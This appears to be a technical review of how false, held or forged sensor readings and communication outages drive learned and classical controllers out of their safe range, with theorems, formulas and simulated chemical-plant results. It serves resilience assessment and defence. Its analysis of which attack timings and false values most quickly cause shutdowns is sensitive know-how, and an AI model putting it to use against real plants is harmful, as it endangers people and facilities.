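A recurrent network computes its internal state at each step from the previous internal state and the new reading. If it keeps 98% of that state each second, the effect of a false reading on it fades with a time constant of about 50 seconds, whatever the plant does. The plant can return to its setpoint while the internal state is still wrong, and the network's next actions will push the plant away again. The closed-loop matrix therefore has to include the network's internal state as well as the plant's.

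### When a stable plant and a good imitator make an unstable loop

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a loop can fail badly even when the plant is stable and the network closely copies a good controller.

They assume a very strong form of stability. Take two copies of a plant, start them in different states and give them different actions. The plant is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants C (at least 1) and ρ (below 1) such that, for all starting states and all actions,

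distance after t steps ≤ C · ρᵗ · (initial distance) + Σ C · ρᵗ⁻ᵏ · (difference between the actions at step k)

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t. The effect of every difference, in the start or in the actions, must fade at an exponential rate. The constant C leaves room for temporary growth. The example plant meets the definition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.990, while integrating and unstable plants do not meet it. A plant with its policy in the loop can have the property too, and a brief false reading then fades, because it only changes some of the actions.

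In the proof, both the plant and the plant with its expert controller have this property. The core is a pair of plants with two state variables, p and q, and two actions, u₁ and u₂. With the numbers from the paper's simulation, they are:

Plant 1: next p = 1.125p + 0.1875q + u₁, next q = −0.1875p + 0.75q + u₂

Plant 2: next p = −0.969p + 0.1875q + u₁, next q = 0.75q + u₂

Both plants are stable without control. In plant 1, a deviation in p would grow by 12.5% a step on its own, but it also pushes q down, which then pulls p back. Each plant has an expert that brings p to zero in one step.

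In the demonstrations for this pair, p starts at zero. Both experts then choose u₁ = −0.1875q and u₂ = 0, and both plants respond identically, so it is impossible to tell from the data which plant is real. A network that copies the experts learns to cancel the effect of q on p. In plant 1, that effect kept p stable. The expert for plant 1 makes up for the loss by correcting p directly, but no demonstration shows that correction.

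Let g be the network's local gain from p to u₁, which the training data do not determine. Each step multiplies a deviation in p by 1.125 + g in plant 1 and by −0.969 + g in plant 2. Plant 1 is stable only if g is below −0.125 and plant 2 only if g is above −0.031, so no value of g stabilizes both. Even with the best compromise, g = −0.078, deviations grow by 4.7% a step in both plants, or about a hundredfold in 100 steps. Taking no action would keep both plants stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

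To move p away from zero, the full construction adds a separate region of states where the expert follows a complicated function that a finite number of demonstrations cannot determine, so the network makes a small error there. The theorem is that, for some plant in the family, the error in operation is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Here H is the number of steps, and over 100 steps 1.05ᴴ is about 130.

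The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, provided the policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. A second theorem, for plants that may be unstable by themselves, places no restrictions on the policy and shows that the error can double at every step. Its proof needs a plant with many state variables, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps.

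Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-variable version of plant 1. They trained networks on 8,192 demonstrations, ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points and measured how far the plant strayed in the direction where the expert keeps it at zero. With ordinary imitation, this error grew rapidly as the run got longer. It also rose during training, while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions and no action gave larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and by the end both did better than every learned policy.

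### Learning errors and false readings

All the sensors in that work are accurate, and the error lies in the network. The link to false readings is that both kinds of error change the action. Al Makdah and colleagues put them into one formula. Their limit on how far the plant strays from the expert's path is proportional to

Lipschitz constant × largest reading error + largest learning error

provided that this sum is small enough for the plant to stay in the region they analyse.

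However, a learning error can also change the closed-loop factor, as the wrong value of g does above, and it acts at every step. A brief false reading pushes the plant but doesn't change the network, so the push fades if the factor is below 1 in every direction. The theorem therefore doesn't show that false readings grow in learned loops. It shows that an imitator with low training error may have a factor above 1 in directions its demonstrations never covered. Normal operation may rarely move the plant in such a direction, so a false reading could be the first thing that does.

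The theorem is also a worst-case result about specially built plants. It assumes that the learning method is not given the plant's dynamics and cannot try out its policy. Reinforcement learning in a simulator does not meet these assumptions, although the simulator may model the plant inaccurately.

### Ways around the theorem

Among the learned policies in the simulation, action chunking gave the best results. The network computes several actions at once, and the actuator carries them out before the network takes another reading. On a stable plant, deviations fade during each chunk because no faulty feedback interferes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that fairly short chunks are enough to stop deviations from growing exponentially if the plant is stable on its own. Predicting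 several actions but carrying out only the first doesn't help.

Suppose the example policy uses chunking, taking a reading every eight seconds and then carrying out eight actions planned from it. Seven out of eight isolated wrong samples have no effect, because the policy never uses them. The eighth affects all eight actions in a chunk, so an error of 10 units moves the plant by 2.6 units, compared with 0.40 for a policy that reads the sensor every second.

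Robot arms often count as stable plants because a fast inner controller carries out the network's position commands. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows for a simple second-order system that position errors grow with this controller's stiffness and shrink with its damping. Ranking two tunings by the network's error on held-out data can therefore give the wrong order.

Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise, also did better than ordinary imitation in the simulation. Their randomness can depend on the state. To show why this might help, Simchowitz and colleagues describe a plant that multiplies its deviation at each step by a number whose size is known and greater than 1, but whose sign is unknown. A policy that guesses the sign at random brings the deviation to zero half the time and multiplies it by twice that size the other half. After ten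 steps, there is about a one in a thousand chance that any deviation remains, but if it does, it is more than a thousand times its original size. The average error is small if each error is capped, but the rare large deviation matters more for a plant that has to stay within a safe range.

If a policy has memory, one false reading can destabilize the loop. In the same example, a policy can work out the multiplier from its first two readings and cancel it from then on. Suppose the multiplier is 2, the first deviation is 0.1 and the first action is zero, so the second deviation is 0.2. If the sensor shows 0.05 instead of 0.2, the policy computes a multiplier of 0.5 and corrects too weakly. The deviation then grows by half at every later step, even though every later reading is true.

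Better training data can also prevent the exponential growth. If the expert's demonstrations spread smoothly over the surrounding states, ordinary imitation is enough, and the error bound grows only in proportion to the length of the run. For unstable plants, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the actions the plant executes but record the actions the expert intended, so that the data show how the expert recovers, and they keep some demonstrations without noise. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that good coverage is enough for linear plants with finitely many states, but that in a model of a controlled plasma an arbitrarily small imitation error can grow into a large one.

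### Networks that shift their own data

A frozen network can also move the plant into states that its training data did not include. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, simulated this with a model of an exoskeleton joint whose stiffness increases with its angle:

next x = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + action + noise

The joint multiplies a small deviation by 1.05 per step near zero and by 1.5 at an angle of one radian. Lippi trained a small network on 150 samples of gentle movement, in which the cubic term hardly matters, and then used it alongside a conventional controller to follow a much larger movement. The joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs. A training method designed to remove bias from the data still left the movement's amplitude distorted by 48%.

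The larger movement would have taken the joint into unfamiliar states with any controller. The experiment therefore shows the danger of leaving the training range more clearly than it shows that the network's own actions were to blame.

When the network kept learning during operation, its mean squared tracking error was 0.0044, compared with 0.12 for the frozen network in the 36 runs that did not diverge. A classical adaptive controller came close, with 0.0062. But continued learning gives the policy another kind of memory, because every reading, including a false one, changes the weights. Lippi capped the size of each update to keep the network from overreacting to brief disturbances. With a higher learning rate and no cap, the error rose to 19.

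## How long and how often readings must be false before the plant leaves its safe range

A stable loop has time to recover after one brief false reading, but when false readings keep coming, it has to recover in the gaps between them. The easiest case to calculate is a held reading, where updates stop and the controller keeps using the last value it received. Engineers call this interruption an outage, and a failing radio link or deliberate jamming may cause it.

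### The balance between good time and lost time

Take the unstable plant from the earlier tables, with its policy tuned to L = 0.95. With true readings, its deviation shrinks at a rate p of about 0.05 per second. With no correction, it grows at a rate q of about 0.02 per second. Suppose that readings are missing for a share s of the time, and that the actuator falls back to its setpoint value whenever they are. Over a long time t,

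change in log(deviation) = −p · (1 − s) · t + q · s · t

The right-hand side is negative, so the deviation fades on average, as long as

s < p / (p + q)

For this plant the limit is 0.05/0.07, or 71%, so the loop can lose seven readings in ten and still settle. The gentler policy with L = 0.99 shrinks deviations by only 1% a second, which lowers the limit to 33%. A self-regulating plant has no such limit, because its deviations shrink even without readings.

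*Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) proves the same rule for linear plants with any number of states. The proof replaces the deviation with a single number, V, called a Lyapunov function, which combines the squares and products of all the deviations into one measure of distance from equilibrium, much as the energy of a swinging weight combines its position and speed. V shrinks at least at one rate while updates arrive and grows at most at another during outages, and these two rates take the places of p and q. *Networked control of nonlinear systems under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear plants.

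A loop can satisfy the rule and still leave its safe range, because the rule describes only the long run. A two-minute outage multiplies the example plant's deviation by nearly 11, even if hours of true readings follow.

### Why the number of outages needs its own limit

After an outage ends, a controller keeps using old data until its next successful update. If it takes a reading once a second, an outage of a tenth of a second that coincides with a reading leaves the action out of date for a whole second. Each outage can therefore keep the action out of date for its own length plus up to one sampling interval. At this sampling rate, a single 60-second outage leaves the action out of date for at most 61 seconds, but sixty separate one-second outages can do so for up to 120 seconds in total.

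*Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (Feng and Tesi, 2016) describes the extreme case, in which interruptions of zero length fall on every sampling instant. The total lost time is zero, but no update gets through, so a limit on lost time alone would allow this pattern.

De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, therefore use two conditions. In every window of length t, wherever it starts,

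number of outages ≤ n₀ + t / D

total lost time ≤ c₀ + r · t

D is the average spacing between outages, and r is the share of time lost in the long run. The constants n₀ and c₀ allow for a temporary cluster of outages or a single long one. The loop stays stable if

r + Δ / D < p / (p + q)

where Δ is the longest interval between update attempts during an outage, and p and q are the rates for V. The extra term Δ/D is the cost of noticing late. Trying more often during an outage makes it smaller.

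Guarantees of this kind can be very conservative. For an unstable plant with two states, the 2015 paper gives a limit of about 3% lost time with a standard controller and about 10% with a stronger one. In a simulation with the stronger controller, the plant stayed under control even though communication was down about 42% of the time. For the standard controller, the proof allows V to grow at about 15 per second during outages, while the plant's own instability makes a squared deviation grow at no more than 3 per second. The proof also has to cover held actions that push the plant the wrong way, and every possible pattern of outages.

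The limit rises if the controller stops relying on the last reading. Feng and Tesi give it a model of the plant, which runs alongside the real one and supplies an estimated state whenever readings are missing. Every true reading resets the model. The condition then becomes

r + Δ / D < 1

No controller can do better, since at 1 the two conditions permit patterns that block every update. The proof also gives the longest possible gap between successful updates:

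longest gap ≤ Δ + (c₀ + n₀ · Δ) / (1 − r − Δ / D)

Suppose Δ is 1 second, outages start every 10 seconds on average, n₀ is 1 and c₀ is 10 seconds. If outages take up half the time, the gap is at most 28.5 seconds, and a small error in the model's starting state grows by a factor of 1.8 on the example plant. If they take up 80% of the time, the gap can reach 111 seconds and the error grows by a factor of 9. The loop is stable in both cases, but the second needs a far wider safe range.

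### A floor on the number of steps to a crash

In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on how soon one unbroken outage could cause a crash. The limit depends on the plant and its safe range, and it again uses V. V₀ is the value of V when the outage begins, and Vcrit is its value at the edge of the safe range, taken where that edge is closest to equilibrium.

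Let G be the largest factor by which the uncontrolled plant can multiply any deviation in one step, with distance measured as the square root of V. After N steps without updates, the distance has grown by at most Gᴺ, so V is at most V₀ · G²ᴺ. To reach Vcrit, the outage must last for

N ≥ log(Vcrit / V₀) / (2 · log G)

rounded up to a whole step. For a simulated inverted pendulum, G is 1.22 and log(Vcrit/V₀) is 3.29, which means that the edge is about five times as far from equilibrium as the starting state. The formula gives 3.29/(2 × 0.199) = 8.3, so the outage must last at least 9 steps.

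Haroon and colleagues then cut off updates from the start of each run and recorded how long an outage had to last to crash at least 95 of 100 runs. They did this for the pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

| Plant | Step | G | log(Vcrit/V₀) | Floor | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.05 s | 1.22 | 3.29 | 9 steps (0.45 s) | 30 steps (1.5 s) |
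| Cart-pole | 0.04 s | 1.23 | 1.02 | 3 steps (0.12 s) | 30 steps (1.2 s) |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.04 s | 1.26 | 2.21 | 5 steps (0.20 s) | more than 80 steps (over 3.2 s) |

The quadrotor test stopped at 80 steps, when 91% of runs crashed. All three tests used a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller with a fixed formula. A learned policy would have the same floor for the same plant and safe range, but could have a different measured threshold.

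Much of the gap between the two columns arises because they measure different things. The floor assumes that the deviation always points in the fastest-growing direction and that the plant leaves its safe range at the nearest point on the edge. Most real deviations start in another direction and meet the edge farther out. The measured threshold is also the point at which nearly every run fails, so many runs may have failed well before it.

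The published floor is too high for some runs, because V₀ is an average over 100 starting states and some runs begin farther out. A pendulum that starts at twice the typical distance has four times the V, and its floor is only 5 steps.

### Where the floor does not apply

The proof assumes that the actuator holds the action that would keep the plant at equilibrium, but in an actual outage it may hold a different action. Haroon and colleagues treat the resulting extra push as a bounded shift and count it as part of the margin between the floor and the measured threshold. That margin was large enough in their three tests, but it may not be in others.

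The unstable example plant shows how much the held action matters. It starts 1 unit above its setpoint, and the actuator can move it by at most 0.2 units a second. No policy can recover it beyond 10 units, as explained in the previous section.

| What the actuator does | Time until the plant is beyond recovery |
|---|---|
| Returns to its setpoint value | 117 s |
| Follows a reading held at 1 unit | 86 s |
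| Pushes at its limit in the wrong direction | 31 s |

The floor formula gives the 117 seconds in the top row. With a held reading, the policy keeps pushing the plant down as if it were still 1 unit too high. This is right at first, but after 17 seconds the plant falls below its setpoint, and the same push drives it further away. In the bottom row, a forged reading makes the policy choose the worst possible action. An assessor who uses the floor to judge forged readings could therefore overestimate the available time almost fourfold.

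The floor also comes from a linear model, and large deviations can grow faster or slower than that model predicts. The tests used the full nonlinear plants, so an unknown share of the gap between the two columns comes from this error.

If G is 1 or less and the held action is the right one, the deviation does not grow, and no number of lost updates can crash the linear model. A wrong action can still move the plant far from its setpoint. If the self-regulating example plant has a reading held at 5 units, a policy with a gain of 4 pushes the plant to about 20 units below its setpoint, passing 10 units below after a minute and a half. For such a plant, the assessor should calculate where it would settle under each action that might plausibly be held. On an integrating plant, the time available is the remaining room divided by the rate of drift. The tank that gained 70 gallons a minute would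 fill 1,400 gallons of free space in 20 minutes.

### One long outage or many short ones

Suppose the unstable example plant loses 60 readings, and its actuator returns to the setpoint value each time. If the losses are consecutive, the deviation grows to 3.3 times its original size. If a true reading follows each lost one, the deviation never exceeds 1.02 times its original size. After 60 lost and 60 true readings, the deviation is 15% of its original size in both cases. Grouping the losses changes only the peak deviation, but a high peak may take the plant out of its safe range.

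Haroon and colleagues prove a general version for their upper bound on V. Every stretch of successful control multiplies the bound by a number below 1, so for a fixed number of lost updates the bound is highest when the outage has no breaks.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that many short outages are worse than one long outage of the same total length, because the two results are measured differently. Short outages can block more updates per second of outage, even though each blocked update does more harm in an unbroken outage. An assessor should therefore find out whether a stated tolerance is given in seconds of outage or in blocked updates.

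In the simulations, regular bursts of four lost steps crashed the classical controller in 3% of pendulum runs and in no cart-pole runs. The same bursts crashed all three learned controllers on each plant in every run, although one of the cart-pole controllers also crashed in 31% of runs without any outage. The learned controllers set their own waiting time between updates and were trained to update sparingly. On the pendulum they waited between 0.28 and 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the classical controller. At 0.40 seconds, one missed update leaves about 0.8 seconds between successful ones, which is longer than the pendulum's floor. Waiting time probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since two pendulum controllers with similar waiting times withstood different amounts of loss.

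The quadrotor is an exception to the rule about unbroken outages. It can fail by tilting or by drifting sideways or vertically too far, and under the classical controller, some interrupted outages made it crash after fewer lost updates than continuous ones did. The theorem is about an upper bound on V, and that bound may not rank real outages correctly. Tests of a plant with several ways to fail should therefore include interrupted outages.

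### How long a learned policy can use an old reading

How long a policy can manage with an old reading also varies from moment to moment. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Freshness and Semantics*, trained a recurrent network to balance a pole on a cart while following a moving target. Without measurement noise, it kept the pole up in every run even when the readings were five steps old. With heavy noise, it succeeded in 85% of runs with readings one step old, but only 22% with readings three steps old. Testing delay alone or noise alone would have missed most of this effect.

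They also measured how long the controller could reuse a single reading before its performance fell by more than a set amount. This time ranged from one step to more than ten, depending on the pole's state and the noise. A single tolerance figure for a loop does not show this variation, so an assessor should ask for the shortest time as well as the average.

Training on longer sensor outages does not reliably increase the length of outage a system can tolerate. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) tests networks that estimate a robot's state when sensing fails. Training on long outages helped some of these networks when several sensing problems occurred together, but it could make control worse when a long outage was the only problem.

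### How much time there is to respond

The floor gives a first estimate of how quickly a safety system has to act. In the pendulum example, the system has 0.45 seconds to notice the outage, switch to a fallback controller, and let the fallback stop the plant's movement. In the cart-pole example, it has only 0.12 seconds. The measured thresholds are too late to use as deadlines, because nearly every run has crashed by then.

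The limit in the calculation should be the last state from which the fallback can recover, not the crash. If the fallback can recover the pendulum only within half the distance to the edge, the minimum duration of false readings drops from 9 steps to 5 (a quarter of a second).

For forged readings, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, offer a more suitable calculation. They assume that an attacker has full control of the computer and can choose any action, and work out how long the plant's inertia will keep it safe. Their remedy is to restart the computer from protected memory before that time runs out. A restart time is acceptable if it passes three checks:

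- The plant stays in its safe range under every possible action until the restart is complete.
- It also stays there while a simple safety controller takes over.
- It ends in a state from which that controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

If the plant is already too close to the edge of its safe range, no restart time passes the safety check, and the safety controller keeps running the plant until it has moved far enough inside that range. Slow plants such as a warehouse heating system allow long intervals between restarts, while a helicopter allows only short ones. Because the safety controller uses the same sensors, the method covers readings that someone alters inside the computer, but not a jammed or faulty sensor.

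The restart can take up much of the available time. In a simulated car-following example, *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) allows at most three control periods under a compromised controller and one for the restart, then requires at least one under the safety controller. The distance to the car in front kept shrinking during the restart because the following car was still faster.

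Detection also takes time, and some false readings escape it. An alarm limits how large an undetected error can be, and *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses that limit to calculate a conservative bound on how long a system of four connected tanks can stay safe under undetected false readings. The paper leaves larger errors as an open problem, because the alarm for them may come late or not at all.

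Some monitoring systems estimate, while the plant is running, how long it will take to reach a dangerous state. If they use the raw readings, a false reading makes the estimate wrong. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) instead calculates the range of states the plant could be in if its readings have been subtly altered, and checks how much of that range is unsafe.

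A simple fallback for outages is a stored list of actions. In *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (Feng and Tesi, 2017), the controller uses a model of the plant to plan several actions ahead and sends them all to the actuator, which works through the list if updates stop. While the list lasts, deviations shrink at the rate p. Once it runs out, the actuator holds the last action, and deviations may grow at the rate q. For deviations to shrink overall, the list must cover more than q/(p + q) of the longest gap. For the example plant, p is 0.05, q is 0.02 and the longest gap is 28.5 seconds, so just over 8 seconds of stored actions would be enough, provided that the model is accurate and the last reading before the outage was true.

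## Steady running, transients and setpoint changes: when a false reading does most harm

How quickly false readings push a plant out of its safe range depends on what the plant is doing when they begin. A fault that has no effect during a day of steady running can push the same plant past a limit within a minute of a setpoint change. The clearest example is a held reading, which stays correct until the plant's state changes.

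### A setpoint step with a held reading

The self-regulating example plant, with its time constant of 100 seconds, has so far had a setpoint of zero. To follow a different setpoint r, the policy needs the action that holds the plant there, which is r itself because the plant's gain is 1, plus a correction for the remaining gap:

u = r + 4(r − reading)

Suppose the plant rests at 0 and the setpoint steps to 10. With true readings, the action jumps to 50 and then falls toward 10 as the plant approaches its new setpoint. The plant is at 6.7 after 22 seconds and at 9.5 after a minute. If the reading instead stays at 0, the action stays at 50. The plant passes 10 after 22 seconds and reaches 22.6 after a minute, on its way to 50.

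The fault does no harm for the first 22 seconds. The plant even reaches its setpoint sooner, because the control action doesn't taper off, and it settles with almost no overshoot if updates resume at that point. If the fault lasts a minute, the plant ends up 12.6 units too high, and this excess fades with the usual time constant of about 20 seconds once true readings return.

A held reading changes the action by the policy gain times the distance the plant would have moved since the last update with true readings. Slow moves are therefore much safer than sudden ones. If the setpoint climbs 10 units over ten minutes, a one-minute hold in the middle of the climb leaves the plant 1 unit away from where true readings would have put it. The same hold after a single 10-unit step leaves it 13 units away.

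The next table shows how much the starting time matters. Each hold lasts a minute, and the setpoint always steps from 0 to 10.

| Updates stop | Highest value the plant reaches |
|---|---|
| 60 s before the step | 10.0 |
| 30 s before the step | 13.0 |
| At the step | 22.6 |
| 20 s after the step | 14.5 |
| 40 s after the step | 11.6 |
| 60 s after the step | 10.6 |
| 100 s after the step | 10.1 |

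A test that starts the fault at one arbitrary moment could easily match a row where almost nothing happens. The first row is harmless only because the updates resume just as the setpoint changes. If a sensor freezes during steady running and nobody notices, the harm begins at the next setpoint change, which may be hours later.

The type of plant also matters, even when the policies are tuned to recover equally fast. This table shows the effect of the same hold at the moment of the step on the three earlier plants, each with a closed-loop factor of 0.95.

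| Plant | Passes the setpoint of 10 after | Value after 60 s | Value if the hold never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulating | 22 s | 22.6 | 50 |
| Integrating | 20 s | 30 | No limit |
| Unstable | 17 s | 57 | No limit |

The three plants behave much alike for the first 20 seconds and move apart only after that.

### What can go wrong in steady running

A held reading is harmless at steady state only if the last value was accurate and nothing disturbs the plant. If sensor noise made the last value 2 units too high, the plant is 3.6 units low after a one-minute hold.

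A controller with a running sum makes this worse. If the held value is half a unit away from the setpoint and ki is 0.1, as before, the sum adds 0.05 units of action every second, even though the plant may have been exactly on target when the updates stopped. In six minutes the action reaches the 20-unit limit used earlier. Steady running therefore does not protect a PI loop against a long hold. The sum also makes the setpoint step more dangerous, with the plant reaching about 38 units after a minute instead of 22.6.

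The policy doesn't correct real disturbances during a hold. A load change that would push the uncontrolled plant 10 units off target moves it 4.5 units in the first minute, compared with 1.9 units when the policy has true readings. In this example, a load change does much less harm than a setpoint step of the same size, because the policy fails to help but doesn't push the plant the wrong way.

### Less room and less actuator power

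Unlike a held reading, an offset has the same effect on a linear loop whether the plant is resting or moving. A sensor that reads 10 units too low for a minute pushes the plant up by 7.6 units in either case. But the distance to the safe limit depends on the setpoint. If the safe range ends at 15, the plant stays within it when the setpoint is 0 but reaches 17.6, outside the range, when the setpoint is 10.

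Operators often have good reasons to run close to a limit. Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, discuss a simulated chemical plant that is cheapest to run steadily when its pressure is as close as possible to the shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa. Keeping at least 100 kPa of margin raises its operating cost by 5%. Operators also have reason to use up the margin during transitions. Every minute of switching a polymer reactor from one product grade to another makes waste, so operators sometimes deliberately overshoot or undershoot setpoints to finish sooner (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025, *HOFLON*).

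Actuator limits can hide a false reading for a while. If the example actuator cannot go beyond 20 units, it runs at that limit for the first 47 seconds after the setpoint step even with true readings. With a held reading, the controller also commands more than 20 units, so the fault makes no difference during those 47 seconds. The plant's output passes 10 only after 69 seconds. A short test would therefore make the loop seem to tolerate a fault whose effect is only delayed.

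The same limits slow recovery when the plant already needs most of the actuator's range. At a setpoint of 0, the example plant takes about 50 seconds to climb from 10 units low to within 1 unit of its target. At a setpoint of 15 it takes about 92 seconds, because holding the plant there uses 15 of the actuator's 20 units. The simulated reactor in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) has ample margin on its cooling, inlet and outlet actuators in normal operation, so a test confined to those conditions would miss this effect.

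*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) gives an example of a real disturbance, in which a simulated plant loses one feed. At normal production, the basic controller keeps the plant within its operating constraints. The paper classifies the same loss at maximum production as a safety gap.

### Evidence from simulated chemical plants

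Several studies have compared the effects of false readings in different operating states, but all of them used conventional controllers, mostly PI. Their results show how the plant contributes to those effects, but a learned policy could respond differently to the same readings.

In *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems*, Huang, Cárdenas and colleagues (2009) simulated a small reactor with three sensors, three valves and a pressure limit of 3,000 kPa. Each run lasted 40 hours, with false readings from hour 10 to hour 30. Holding any one sensor's reading at its last value while the reactor was in steady state had little effect.

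Huang and colleagues then combined the held pressure reading with a second false reading, which showed production at half its true rate. The controller fed in more reactants to make up the apparent shortfall. The pressure rose, but the reading sent to the controller stayed the same, and the true pressure passed the limit in what they call a fairly short time. The false production reading acted like a setpoint change, since it changed the plant's operation while the pressure reading stayed fixed. They call it innocuous, although halving a measurement is a fairly large error. In a separate run they set the production reading to zero and left the pressure reading intact. The pressure rose again, but this time the controller opened a valve to release gas, so the main loss was wasted material.

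The other studies used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant modelled on a real one. It makes two liquid products from four gases, has 41 measurements, and shuts down automatically if a pressure, temperature or liquid level passes a limit. Krotofil and Cárdenas held its reactor pressure reading constant for ten hours, starting at random times. The outcome ranged from a negligible effect to a shutdown, depending on when the hold began. The chance of an unsafe state was fairly low for holds shorter than ten hours and fairly high for those longer than 15, so starting time mattered most for holds of intermediate length. Krotofil and Cárdenas call this an initial evaluation and give no numerical probabilities.

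A year later, Krotofil and colleagues studied holds on the same plant in more detail. Its 18 PI controllers use 16 measurements. Each result averages 50 runs, and during most runs the composition of one feed varied randomly, a disturbance the plant normally absorbs. The team first found the worst case for each measurement by holding it at the highest or lowest value of the whole run. The time to shutdown ranged from 39 minutes to 22 hours, and for two measurements no held value made the plant unsafe.

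In repeat tests without the disturbance, the plant variables stayed close to their setpoints. The time to shutdown more than doubled for three measurements, and for a fourth a shutdown became impossible. This is probably because a reading held at an earlier value is only slightly wrong when the variable barely moves. The paper reports no change this large for the other measurements, so steady running helped some loops far more than others. The worst-case times also rely on hindsight, because the highest value of a run is known only after the run ends. A sensor that fails at a random moment would usually do less harm.

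### When the operating state matters less

A reading frozen at a grossly wrong value has a large error in any operating state, so the harm it does should depend less on that state. The largest set of Tennessee Eastman simulations supports this. In *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022) ran 748 simulations under two control strategies, each for up to 72 hours of plant time.

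In one set of runs, a measurement was replaced with the constant 127, whatever its units. Under the first strategy, the fastest shutdown took six minutes both with and without the feed disturbance, but some of the slower shutdowns came about two hours earlier or later with the disturbance than without it. The second strategy gave the same pattern, and its fastest shutdown took about nine minutes in both cases.

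Other runs used milder false values, the lowest and highest that each measurement had taken in the past, and covered 13 operating conditions for the first strategy and 14 for the second. In these runs, the outcome sometimes depended on the operating condition. For four of the first strategy's 16 measurements, holding the reading at its past minimum gave an average run of between 66 and 67 hours, with a standard deviation of about 19 hours. Those figures are consistent with the plant running for the full 72 hours in 12 conditions and shutting down within two to four hours in the remaining one. Tests in only those 12 conditions would have made the fault look harmless.

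The control strategy also made a large difference, even though the physics of the plant was the same. With the constant false value and no disturbance, 15 of 16 measurements could cause a shutdown under the first strategy and 7 of 10 under the second. For one measurement that both strategies use, shutdown came after more than eight hours under the first and less than nine minutes under the second. Results for one controller therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another, especially when one is a conventional controller and the other is a neural network.

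### Tests of learned controllers

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of learned controllers. The simulated plant has one state and a varying time constant. At every step, a reinforcement learning policy adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, either PID or model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model to plan several actions ahead. The faults in the controller's readings are noise, delay, drift and periods when the last value is held.

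The MPC versions gave the smoothest response and the smallest deviations during disturbances, while the PID versions reacted more sharply around the false readings. The most resilient policies were rewarded in training for reducing a combination of present and accumulated error. Policies rewarded only for reducing the present error from one step to the next converged faster but handled noise and delay less well.

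The study doesn't vary the start of a fault relative to a setpoint change, and one of its scores would make such a comparison difficult. The score for adaptive capacity is

1 − (mean squared error after recovery) / (mean squared error before the attack)

with results below 0 counted as 0. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier performance scores 0. If a setpoint change falls just before the fault, the earlier error is large, and the same controller can score close to 1. Comparing each run with an identical run that has true readings avoids this problem.

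The 13 test scenarios in the 2026 work on reasoning models include disturbances and setpoint changes at several production levels, but no sensor or actuator faults. No published study appears to start the same false reading at different points of a transient in a process run by a learned controller. Researchers have chosen when to feed false observations to game-playing agents, and the next section covers that work.

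### Whether the policy has practised transients

A network tends to do best in the states that were most common in its training data. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025), which trains networks to imitate a model predictive controller for type 1 diabetes, warns that unfiltered data can make a network perform well in common states and badly in rare ones. Most continuous plants spend most of their time near steady state, so their operating records contain few transients unless someone selects data to include them.

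The reward can shift the emphasis further. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, the reward at time t in a training run of length T is multiplied by

(exp(5t/T) − 1) / (exp(5) − 1)

According to the paper, this weighting emphasizes the later, near-steady stage over the initial transient. The first half of a run carries about 6% of the total weight and the last fifth about 65%. The policy still passes through the transient in every run, but poor control there counts for very little. The feed temperature also varies randomly throughout, so the process still varies somewhat in the late stage.

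A learned controller can track poorly or become unstable when a setpoint lies outside its training range. Bloor and colleagues trained a plain network and a policy with a built-in PID layer on setpoints for product concentration between 0.1 and 0.8. The plain network tracked a setpoint of 0.075 poorly, and the loop with the PID layer became unstable at 0.88. Near the highest achievable concentration, extra heat destroys the product faster, so the policy gain has to fall and may have to change sign. Training on a range that included this region lowered the policy's gain and stabilized the loop.

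None of those runs included a false reading beyond ordinary measurement noise. But a deviation caused by a false reading can grow at the new setpoint even if it would have faded at the old one, because the closed-loop factor has changed.

Other projects train mainly on transients. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) keeps the part of each training run before the plant settles and drops most of the rest, because it finds the transient more informative. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) trains a network specifically to make a nuclear reactor follow changing power demand.

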